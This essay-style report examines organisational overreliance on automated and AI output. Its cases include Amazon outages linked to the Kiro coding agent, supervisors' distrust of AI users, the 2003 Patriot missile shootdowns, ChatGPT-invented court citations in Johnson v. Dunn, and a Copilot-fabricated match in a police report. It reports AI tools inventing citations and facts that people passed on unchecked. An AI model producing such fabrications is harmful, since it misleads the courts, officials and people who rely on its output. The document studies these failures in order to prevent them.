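The first case is an outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that it happened after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon's reply that this was "user error, not AI error", because the employee had wider permissions than expected and Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon also said that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that a reported second outage of its cloud business never happened, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. Amazon therefore accepts that someone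 was using an AI tool but denies that the tool was to blame. The Decoder reports that Amazon introduced mandatory peer review afterwards.

The second case is a run of failures on Amazon's shopping website in March 2026, one of which lasted six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" among the causes of a series of incidents, and that someone removed the phrase before the meeting about the document. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

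Amazon's account of that incident describes overreliance, since the engineer acted on a wrong answer. In the same statement, Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames systems that let the mistake spread too far. Better safeguards would have limited the damage, but the engineer would still have accepted bad advice.

It is unclear whether Amazon then required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) states in its headline that it would, but Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. According to CNBC, a senior vice president wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop, a phrase that could mean many things.

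No published evidence shows that pressure to use AI led to either mistake. A few outages also cannot show whether engineers make more errors with AI than without it, because nobody outside Amazon knows how many changes went well.

### Supervisors who distrust AI users

When a company orders its staff to use AI, a worker's own boss may still think less of her for using it. Samuel Meyers, Roman Briker and Yochanan Bigman studied this in six experiments and field studies, published in The Leadership Quarterly in 2026. Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the science site Hayadan, describes five of them as economic games in which participants decided whether to trust another person and could gain or lose real money. The first two had 392 and 601 participants. In the remaining study, academic supervisors assessed real work by graduate students.

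In one of the games, supervisors trusted 68% of reports by employees who had worked without AI and 24% of those by employees who had used it (Tangermann, 2026, *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*). The supervisors knew whether the employee had used AI but did not base their decision on the quality of the work, so the 44-point gap does not show that they had noticed bad reports. They may have expected AI to make mistakes or thought less of a person who used it.

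The trust penalty remained when company policy only allowed AI. Blizovsky reports that it shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the policy explicitly encouraged AI. Dolan (2026) describes the same exception in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*. Tangermann writes that the penalty persists even where companies encourage AI, which conflicts with both accounts, although a penalty too small to detect may still exist. A policy does not make a report more accurate, so its effect suggests that supervisors were partly judging the employee's character. But they may also have assumed that a company would encourage only a tool it had tested.

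Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found something similar among people in general. Across four experiments with 4,439 participants, people expected others to think less of them for using AI at work. As Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* explains, observers did see AI users as lazier, less diligent and less competent, and judged them more harshly than they judged people who had asked a colleague for help.

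The penalty for using AI depended on who was judging. A poster by Reif (2024) reports that, in a hiring task with money at stake, participants who did not use AI were less likely to hire candidates who did. Two employees who follow the same company order may therefore fare differently if one has a manager who uses AI every day and the other's manager never uses it.

### What colleagues see when people hide their use

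Suppose a company counts the tokens its staff use, but a department head thinks that people who use AI are lazy. Her staff are safest if they use AI enough to appear in the company's records and avoid mentioning it to her. The records then overstate how much useful work people do with AI, and because staff rarely talk about using it, AI use in the department seems rarer than it is.

Reif told PsyPost that one reason for the research was industry surveys suggesting that people hide their AI use. Meyers and colleagues worry about "shadow AI", meaning undisclosed AI use at work. Their experiments show a motive for hiding AI use, but not how many employees hide it.

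Usage records can miss AI use even when nobody is hiding it. In He and colleagues' study, 113 developers had no recorded use of the two main tools, yet 36 of them had submitted at least one change labelled as AI-written. Labelled changes also received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion. Closer scrutiny is useful if AI-written code has unfamiliar faults, but where developers decide whether to label their changes, the delay gives them a reason not to.

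Concealment also affects which results colleagues hear about. Suppose two teams each use an AI assistant for 100 tasks, and in each team 80 turn out well and 20 badly. In one team, the boss rewards AI use, so people advertise their successes and keep quiet about most failures. In the other, the boss disapproves, so people rarely mention AI, and colleagues hear about it mainly when something goes wrong.

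| | Boss rewards AI use | Boss disapproves of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Good results known to involve AI, out of 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Bad results known to involve AI, out of 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Assistant's apparent success rate | 94% | 44% |

The assistant succeeds 80% of the time in both teams. A newcomer who learns from colleagues in the first team will expect too few mistakes and probably rely on the assistant too much. In the second team, a newcomer will expect far too many mistakes and probably rely on it too little. Asking more colleagues would not help, since they have all heard the same selection of stories.

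People who hide their use of AI also lose a way to check its output. A worker who wants to ask a colleague what is wrong with the assistant's summary of a contract has to admit where it came from. If she passes the summary off as her own, the colleague may read it less closely, assuming she has read the contract.

Researchers who found that disclosing AI use lowers trust suggest that companies could build a culture in which such use is normal and accepted (The Conversation, 2025). This idea has some support, since the penalty shrinks when a policy encourages AI use. But if the company encourages use and counts only tokens, its staff still have no reason to report failures. A department head could instead ask people at each meeting to describe a mistake the AI assistant made and how they caught it, and give them credit for the answer.

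## The Patriot missile crews of 2003

Companies such as Shopify and Coinbase told their staff to use AI, but did not tell them to believe its answers. The US Army, by contrast, trained its Patriot air-defence missile crews to trust the system's software. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The Patriot of 2003 predates today's AI. Its computer compared what the radar detected with criteria that engineers had programmed. The case is still useful because official inquiries examined both what the crews did and how the Army had prepared them, which rarely happens after a mistake in an office. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an inquiry by the Royal Air Force (RAF). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, published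 a short summary of a secret report. The US Army's inquiries are also secret, though some quotations from them are public.

### How the system chose a target

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a missile. The computer uses the object's flight path and a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends out a radio signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft automatically replies with a code. If that equipment fails, the aircraft sends no reply, just as a missile would not.

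The Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operators are meant to add what the computer lacks, such as knowledge of the wider situation, and they can abort an interceptor in flight.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began studying the Patriot in the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army fielded the system in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. By 2002, official guidance had made that mode the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown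 University.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

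The crew had about a minute to decide, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. But the RAF inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The computer already took a missing IFF reply into account when it classified a target. The crew may have seen the missing reply as separate confirmation that the target was hostile, but it was weaker evidence than that.

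The crew also lacked information they should have had. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had not been given codes for the unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The encrypted form was working at the battery, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault. The Ministry of Defence thinks its power supply had probably failed without triggering a cockpit warning.

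### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so the system could not fire. Two days after the loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it, but nobody died.

In early April, the system showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, he wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, it fired. The interceptor uses its own seeker to find its target in the last part of its flight. There was no ballistic missile to detect, and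 it hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot.

The Defense Science Board gives a simpler account, in which the system classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. It also warns that investigators often had too little data to establish exactly what went wrong.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough information to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. Either way, the F/A-18 shootdown is a poor example of a person accepting a machine's wrong answer, because the director took the false track seriously enough to prepare for it, but nobody decided to fire. Commanders had become more cautious after the Tornado shootdown, and the precaution they took gave crews a new way to make a mistake.

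### How much trust the software deserved

US batteries fired at 11 targets during the war. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. None of the 11 was an anti-radiation missile, and the only one misidentified as such was the Tornado.

The software could be very reliable and still produce this result. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights. If the software mistook one flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would produce about two false alarms. With nine real missiles, two of the 11 alarms would be false. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same two false alarms would have been about 0.2% of the total, and crews would have been right to trust almost every alarm.

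The Defense Science Board also notes that the Patriot ran largely automatically and that its operators "were trained to trust the system's software". That design and training suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

### Where the trust came from

Hawley traces the crews' trust to the Gulf War of 1991, when Patriot crews first used the automatic mode in combat. They needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles because ballistic missiles move too fast for people to control every step of an engagement. He writes that the Army came home "very full of itself" about the Patriot, and that this self-congratulation turned into complacency and then unwarranted trust.

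The record of 1991 did not justify so much confidence. Scientists disputed how well the Patriot had worked against the Scuds. In the last days of the war, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, attributes the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted crews would leave the system running that long.

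In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. After the Gulf War, he writes, the Army gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. Senior officers who think a machine seldom makes mistakes may see little reason to pay for people who can catch its errors.

Crews picked up this confidence in training. The RAF inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a culture of "trusting the system without question", a phrase that seems to come from the Army's secret inquiries. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) quotes the Army board's complaint that training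 emphasised "rote drills" over judgment. Units also assessed crews on those drills, so a soldier probably had little to gain by stopping to question a classification.

### Faults that never reached the crews

Before the war, the Army had evidence that crews should not trust the Patriot unquestioningly. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified targets, but developers did not fully correct the problem, and training and battle procedures did not reflect the results. *Machine Failing* (2024) cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre as saying testers had found that the Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, as it did when it killed the Tornado's crew, but that nobody fixed the fault or taught operators about it.

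Identification friend or foe (IFF) was also a known weakness. The Defense Science Board wrote that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and said it was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix the problem. Some pilots feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars so often locked on to them.

*Machine Failing* blames the way the Army buys software. The Patriot's main contractor, Raytheon, collected most user feedback only when a design was nearly complete and changes had become expensive. This helps explain why a fault stayed in the software, but not why the Army left it out of training, since telling crews about it required no new code. Hawley suggests that the Patriot's apparent success in 1991 made its users less inclined to press the developers about misclassification.

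Crews could hardly discover the fault themselves, because the Patriot system rarely misclassified friendly aircraft and, as the RAF inquiry found, training had not focused on recognising false alarms. As in the cascade model, the crews had almost no evidence of their own to weigh against what their superiors told them.

### What the inquiries found and what Hawley infers

The RAF inquiry and the Defense Science Board both found that crews learned to trust the system. The RAF inquiry also named firing doctrine and training as contributory factors in the Tornado's loss. Hawley attributes the crews' trust to complacency after 1991, an explanation that appears in neither published summary. The diagnosis of "automation bias", meaning unwarranted reliance on automation, is also his.

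Hawley has unusually good evidence for his view. His team read the Army's inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. But Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study in 2004, already believed that the crews had shown "absolute trust in automation". He wanted to know how the Army had reached the point where such accidents were almost inevitable, and did not want another reconstruction of the events. So Hawley's account explains why crews might have trusted the system too much, but doesn't measure how much the crew that shot down the Tornado trusted it. Hawley had also predicted trouble in 1992, which may have made him more willing to see the accidents as proof that he was right.

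The Defense Science Board finished its work in June 2004, four months before Hawley's team first reported, so its finding about training does not depend on the team's work. CSET and *Machine Failing*, which came later, provide less independent support because both rely on Hawley for much of what they write about the crews' trust.

### Explaining the error and explaining the trust

Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's loss had no single cause. The main explanations other than misplaced trust apply differently to the two shootings.

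| Explanation | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty IFF | An encrypted reply would have prevented the shooting | Probably irrelevant if the track was of a missile that did not exist |
| Missing communications | A wider picture would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft | Headquarters was in contact and gave the order itself |
| Little time | The crew had about a minute, but waiting would probably have helped | Ballistic missiles leave little time, but nobody chose to fire |
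| Poor training | Crews had not practised enough with false alarms | The director may not have understood what his order would do |

The faulty IFF and the computer's broad criteria explain why the Patriot misclassified the Tornado, but not why the crew accepted the classification. Similarly, a bad scan may cause an AI assistant to misread a contract, but it doesn't explain why a lawyer signs the contract without reading it. Besides misplaced trust, the possible explanations for the crew's decision are the reasons they had to fire even if they doubted the computer.

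Fear for their own lives was one such reason. Suppose a real missile would kill ten people at the battery, and a friendly aircraft carries two. A crew that values all these lives equally should fire whenever it puts the chance of a real missile above one in six. A crew could therefore think the computer was probably wrong and still fire. The crew's training had covered threats in general rather than those specific to Iraq, and better information about Iraq's weapons might have persuaded them that an anti-radiation missile was unlikely.

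*Machine Failing* argues that even crews with more experience would have had too little time and information to make the Patriot much safer. This is plausible for the F/A-18 but less convincing for the Tornado, because that crew did not need to identify the target. They only needed to wait a little longer, but they had been trained to fire early.

The Tornado shooting is therefore fairly good evidence that the Army's trust in the Patriot contributed to overreliance, but it does not show that trust alone would have caused the shooting. The same doctrine applied to all of the Army's batteries in the war, of which there were up to 40, and most never fired at a friendly aircraft. No published inquiry compares crews taught to trust the system with crews taught to doubt it. The evidence also concerns doctrine and training rather than a local leader, since neither public summary describes a commander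 who praised the Patriot to the crew that shot down the Tornado.

CSET roughly compares the Patriot crews with the US Navy, whose Aegis air-defence system has similar automatic functions. The Navy taught its sailors to rely more on their own judgment. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people, after reporting that it was a descending military aircraft. Aegis had correctly shown that it was a civilian aircraft and was climbing. On CSET's account, the crew relied too little on the system. But *Machine Failing* describes a confusing display, and the crew may have been reading another aircraft's data. Two accidents 15 years apart are also not enough to establish how much an organisation's attitude to automation affects its errors.

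### What the Army changed

After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in combat, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask. Hawley writes that the order in effect took the Patriot out of the war. The restriction did no harm because Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriot needed to stop. If it had, crews who had relied on the system too much could have been left relying on it too little.

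The inquiries and Hawley's team recommended more lasting changes, with mixed results.

| Recommended change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Give operators more control over firing | The Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, in which the Patriot fires only with an operator's explicit consent |
| Train crews to handle false alarms and surprises | The Army added cases like those of 2003 and taught crews to question classifications, but did not lengthen training much |
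| Keep crews in their posts long enough to become experts | The Army was still moving people on too soon in 2017 |
| Make the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every IFF failure | The Ministry of Defence was making this change in May 2004 |

Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a trial in which experienced soldiers coached Patriot crews through difficult cases. The trial went well, and the Army let units buy the extra training equipment but did little to adopt the coaching. The Pentagon's head of operational testing had recently concluded that the Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

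Consent is also a limited safeguard if operators give it automatically. CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Weapon Safe returns that decision to a person but doesn't make them more likely to get it right. By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley considers the most important change. Crews still made similar mistakes in tests, especially in situations they had not rehearsed.

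## Court filings and police advice that colleagues passed on unchecked

The law firm Butler Snow warned its lawyers in 2023 that AI chatbots make things up. In May 2025, one of those lawyers filed two court motions containing five false citations from ChatGPT. He trusted the senior colleague who had added them, and did not know that they came from an AI.

In Johnson v. Dunn, Frankie Johnson, a prisoner in Alabama, sued Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prison system. The law firm Butler Snow was defending Dunn. Judge Anna Manasco's *Sanctions Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025) set out who had done what.

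### Five citations that nobody looked up

William Cranford drafted two motions, the first for permission to question Johnson under oath and the second for a court order making him hand over documents and answer written questions. Cranford sent both to his supervisors, Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford.

Reeves had first used ChatGPT to plan family trips and look up diets, and later for background research at work. This time he asked it for cases to support two points of law, then put four into the first motion and one into the second without looking any of them up. He thought he was supporting a well-established position, according to ABA Journal's *AI-hallucinated cases end up in more court filings*.

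Cranford read the changes for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed both motions. Lunsford was too busy to read the first motion. He scanned the second, mainly its facts and headings, and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes. Johnson's lawyers noticed the problem soon afterwards. The only case they could find under one of the cited names was a 1939 appeal about a traffic offence.

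| Lawyer | Position | Part in the motions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reeves | Partner, deputy head of the practice group | Added the ChatGPT citations | Sanctioned |
| Cranford | "Of counsel", neither partner nor associate | Drafted, signed and filed both | Sanctioned |
| Lunsford | Partner, head of the practice group | Scanned one; his name was on both | Sanctioned |
| Chism | Associate | Received copies of the drafts; his name was on the first | Released |
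| Potter | Lawyer at the firm | None; Cranford put her name on the second by mistake | Released |

The firm had a clear policy on AI. In June 2023 it told all its lawyers by e-mail that AI output "can appear perfectly researched and logical while in fact it is wholly inaccurate". Lawyers needed written permission from the head of their practice group to use AI for research, and had to check every result by traditional methods. Reeves admitted that he knew the policy and broke it. The firm could also afford to check his work. Artigliere (2025) notes in *When AI Policies Fail* that it had received more than $40 million from the client since 2020.

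But the policy put the duty to check on the person who used the AI. A colleague who received the result without knowing its source had no reason to think the policy applied to him. The firm's general counsel also conceded that the firm needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify whatever they sign, even if a senior lawyer sent it.

### Relying on AI without knowing it

Cranford told the court that he had never used a public chatbot to find citations for a filing, so a count of lawyers who use AI for legal research would have listed him as a non-user. He still relied on ChatGPT, because he acted on its output. Neither usage records nor a survey of trust in AI would have revealed his reliance.

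Cranford trusted Reeves, and the group's custom encouraged him to. Lunsford explained that whoever added a citation was expected to make sure it was right, and that he would not have expected Cranford to check a senior lawyer's additions. Supervisors seldom added citations, and when they did, they mostly copied them from earlier briefs.

That custom had worked well for at least two years, until Reeves changed where he got his citations. After the hearing, Butler Snow paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from cases involving any of the five lawyers. Morgan Lewis found no other invented cases, and none that were irrelevant to the point they were cited for.

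Suppose a junior lawyer thinks that a partner's citations are right 99% of the time and a chatbot's 60% of the time. He may accept the partner's citations unchecked but look up the chatbot's. If the partner passes on a chatbot's citations without checking them or saying where he found them, the junior will trust them as much as the partner's own. This can happen even if the partner doesn't mean to hide his use of AI.

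Lunsford also said that in more than a decade he had never before known Reeves to add a citation without validating it. Manasco gave this little weight because Lunsford described no process by which he would have found out. The Morgan Lewis review suggests that Lunsford was right about recent years, but he had no way of knowing this, like the agents in Biswas's simulation who skip checks.

Several names on a document can make it look better checked than it is. Suppose a lawyer who knows that nobody else will check the citations looks them up in 90% of filings, leaving 10% unchecked. Three lawyers who count on one another might each look them up in only 40%. About 22% of filings would then go unchecked, even if each lawyer decided independently. In Alabama the decisions were not independent, because all three lawyers followed the same custom.

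### What the judge expected of each lawyer

Reeves told Manasco that the error was his and that he hoped she would not punish his colleagues for it, but she sanctioned all three. Under the usual federal rule, a lawyer who presents a motion certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it, but that rule exempts motions of this kind. Manasco therefore used the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or something equivalent. She found that the two colleagues' conduct met this demanding standard even though they did not know about the AI.

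Manasco's reasons differed for each lawyer. Reeves had ignored repeated warnings. Cranford had a duty to check what he signed, and even a spot check would have exposed the problem. Lunsford was in charge but had neither checked the motions nor asked anyone else to. According to her, he "simply assumed the truth of what was in the draft", or assumed that someone else would check. He had also asked to miss the hearing only hours after she ordered it, before looking into how far the problem went.

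Manasco reprimanded the three publicly, removed them from the case and referred them to the bodies that license lawyers. They also had to send her order to every lawyer in their firm, and to the clients, opponents and judges in all their pending cases. She thought fines were too weak because other courts had fined lawyers for the same thing and it kept happening. She released the firm because it had made reasonable efforts to prevent the misconduct.

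Butler Snow argued that its legal points were correct because real cases supported them. Judge Manasco called this "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the sanctions for it. She reasoned that reducing them would make unverified AI more tempting to lawyers who are already confident of their conclusion. Those lawyers are also the least likely to check, because they have no reason to suspect a false case that agrees with them.

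### An invented football match

At West Midlands Police, in England, staff passed AI output up the ranks. The force was planning for a match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The force advised a safety advisory group, a panel that advises the city council on public events. On 16 October the panel decided that Maccabi's fans should not attend.

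British police call the officer who sets the strategy for an operation the gold commander, and the one who plans how to carry it out the silver commander. In a letter to Parliament, the chief constable, Guildford (2026), traced the path of one false claim:

1. On 5 September an intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and e-mailed the results to the silver commander.
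2. The silver commander noted them in his plan.
3. On 17 September the intelligence manager briefed them to the first meeting of the gold group.
4. On 23 October they went into a written report for the panel, which gave Maccabi's last UK match as one against West Ham in November 2023.

No such match took place. When members of Parliament asked Guildford about it on 1 December, he admitted the mistake but blamed "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he said that officers had found the match through Google, and added, "We do not use AI." According to Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026), he apologised days later and said he had honestly believed what colleagues told him. So he had twice passed on an unchecked explanation of the error.

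The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) accepts that the chief constable did not mean to mislead Parliament. But others in the force knew by 6 January that Copilot had been used, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". Chief constables decide which tools their forces use, as the Home Office minister Jones (2026) explained in the parliamentary answer *Police*. Nobody had authorised Copilot, and the chief constable did not know that his staff had used it.

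The invented match probably did little to bring about the ban, because the panel decided a week before it received the written report. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, found that the force's spoken briefing on 16 October did not include the match. But the panel's chairman meant to use the report to reconsider the ban. The Home Affairs Committee also saw confidential evidence that Copilot had produced some of the force's claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024. A letter that the gold commander sent the chairman on 10 October, before the ban, contained some information from an AI search.

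Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, lists eight inaccuracies in the report and traces only one, the West Ham match, to AI. Another was the claim that 5,000 officers had policed the Amsterdam match. Dutch commanders told his inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 when talking about a match in Paris. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's view of Maccabi's fans, meaning that it too readily accepted information that fitted what it already believed.

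Cranford and the police commanders both trusted the person whose job it was to know. Respect for rank might explain why Cranford deferred to a supervisor, but not why the commanders accepted the work of someone below them. The panel then trusted the police in the same way. The Home Affairs Committee thought the panel should have challenged the police evidence, since what happened in Amsterdam was on the public record.

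In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating Guildford, who had by then retired, along with three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, and that Guildford may have failed to ensure the report received enough scrutiny. The IOPC has not yet reached any findings.

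### Labels and named checkers

If Reeves had labelled his citations "from ChatGPT", Cranford would have had a strong reason to check them. A label on the West Ham match would have given the commanders the same reason, and Guildford could have answered Parliament correctly. But labelling depends on the person who used the AI. Reeves would have been admitting that he had breached firm policy, and the intelligence manager was using a tool that nobody had approved. People are less likely to label AI-generated work when their organisation has a stricter ban on AI.

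A better rule might be to give the source of every claim, whether or not AI was involved. A missing source would then stand out, and the rule would also have caught the figure of 5,000 officers. Marking who added something is not enough. In the first motion, Reeves's changes appeared as tracked edits, so Cranford could see which citations came from his supervisor, and he still left them alone.

Naming someone other than the person who added the citations to check them would have helped in Alabama. The group's custom already made the person who added them responsible for checking, and he did not do it. The police had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating information, but Cooke found that some of the report's contents never passed through it and that the commander in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing the report. A named checker is therefore useful only if a document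 cannot go out without that person's approval. Butler Snow has promised a similar procedure, in which someone must confirm before filing that each citation exists, is accurate and is relevant.

### Whether everyone must recheck everything

The third remedy is to make every signatory check the whole document. One objection is that organisations exist to divide up work, and could hardly function if nobody relied on colleagues' work. At five minutes per citation, each lawyer would have needed 200 hours to check the 2,400 citations that Morgan Lewis reviewed, so three signatories would have spent 600 hours in total and found nothing wrong.

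A rough calculation supports checking each citation once but not three times. Suppose that a false citation takes up 500 hours of the firm's time in hearings and reviews, or 6,000 times as long as a check. A check then saves time if more than one citation in 6,000 is false. There were five false citations and some 2,400 sound ones, or about one false in 480, so the first check is well worth making. If the first checker misses one false citation in 20, a second check saves time only if more than one in 300 was false to begin with, which is above the rate here. This leaves out the burden on the opponent, the court and the client, which would justify more checking.

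Manasco's order contains an answer to the objection, although she did not discuss it in general terms. She did not expect everyone who saw a draft to recheck it, since she released Chism, who had received copies. She faulted Lunsford for failing to check "or even to ask someone else to check for him", which implies that lawyers may delegate the checking, but she held that the signer remains responsible. She quoted the Supreme Court's description of a signer's duty as "personal, nondelegable", and cited a case in which a court sanctioned lawyers who had lent their signatures to a motion they never saw. Her order leaves open what would have happened if Lunsford had asked for a check and Cranford had not done it. On the strict view in that earlier case, Lunsford would still have been liable.

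The check she had in mind for Cranford was also small. All four cases that Reeves added to the first motion were false, so looking up any one of them would have exposed the problem. Spot checks are less reliable when only some of the cases are false. If only one of the four had been false, a single lookup would have missed it three times out of four.

The police have no direct equivalent of a lawyer's signature on a motion. In its April 2026 response to the Home Affairs Committee, the government promised to explore stronger guidance for safety advisory groups. A chief constable cannot look up every football match in his officers' briefings, but Guildford had five weeks between the first and second times MPs asked him about AI to find out who had made the search and ask how they had done it.
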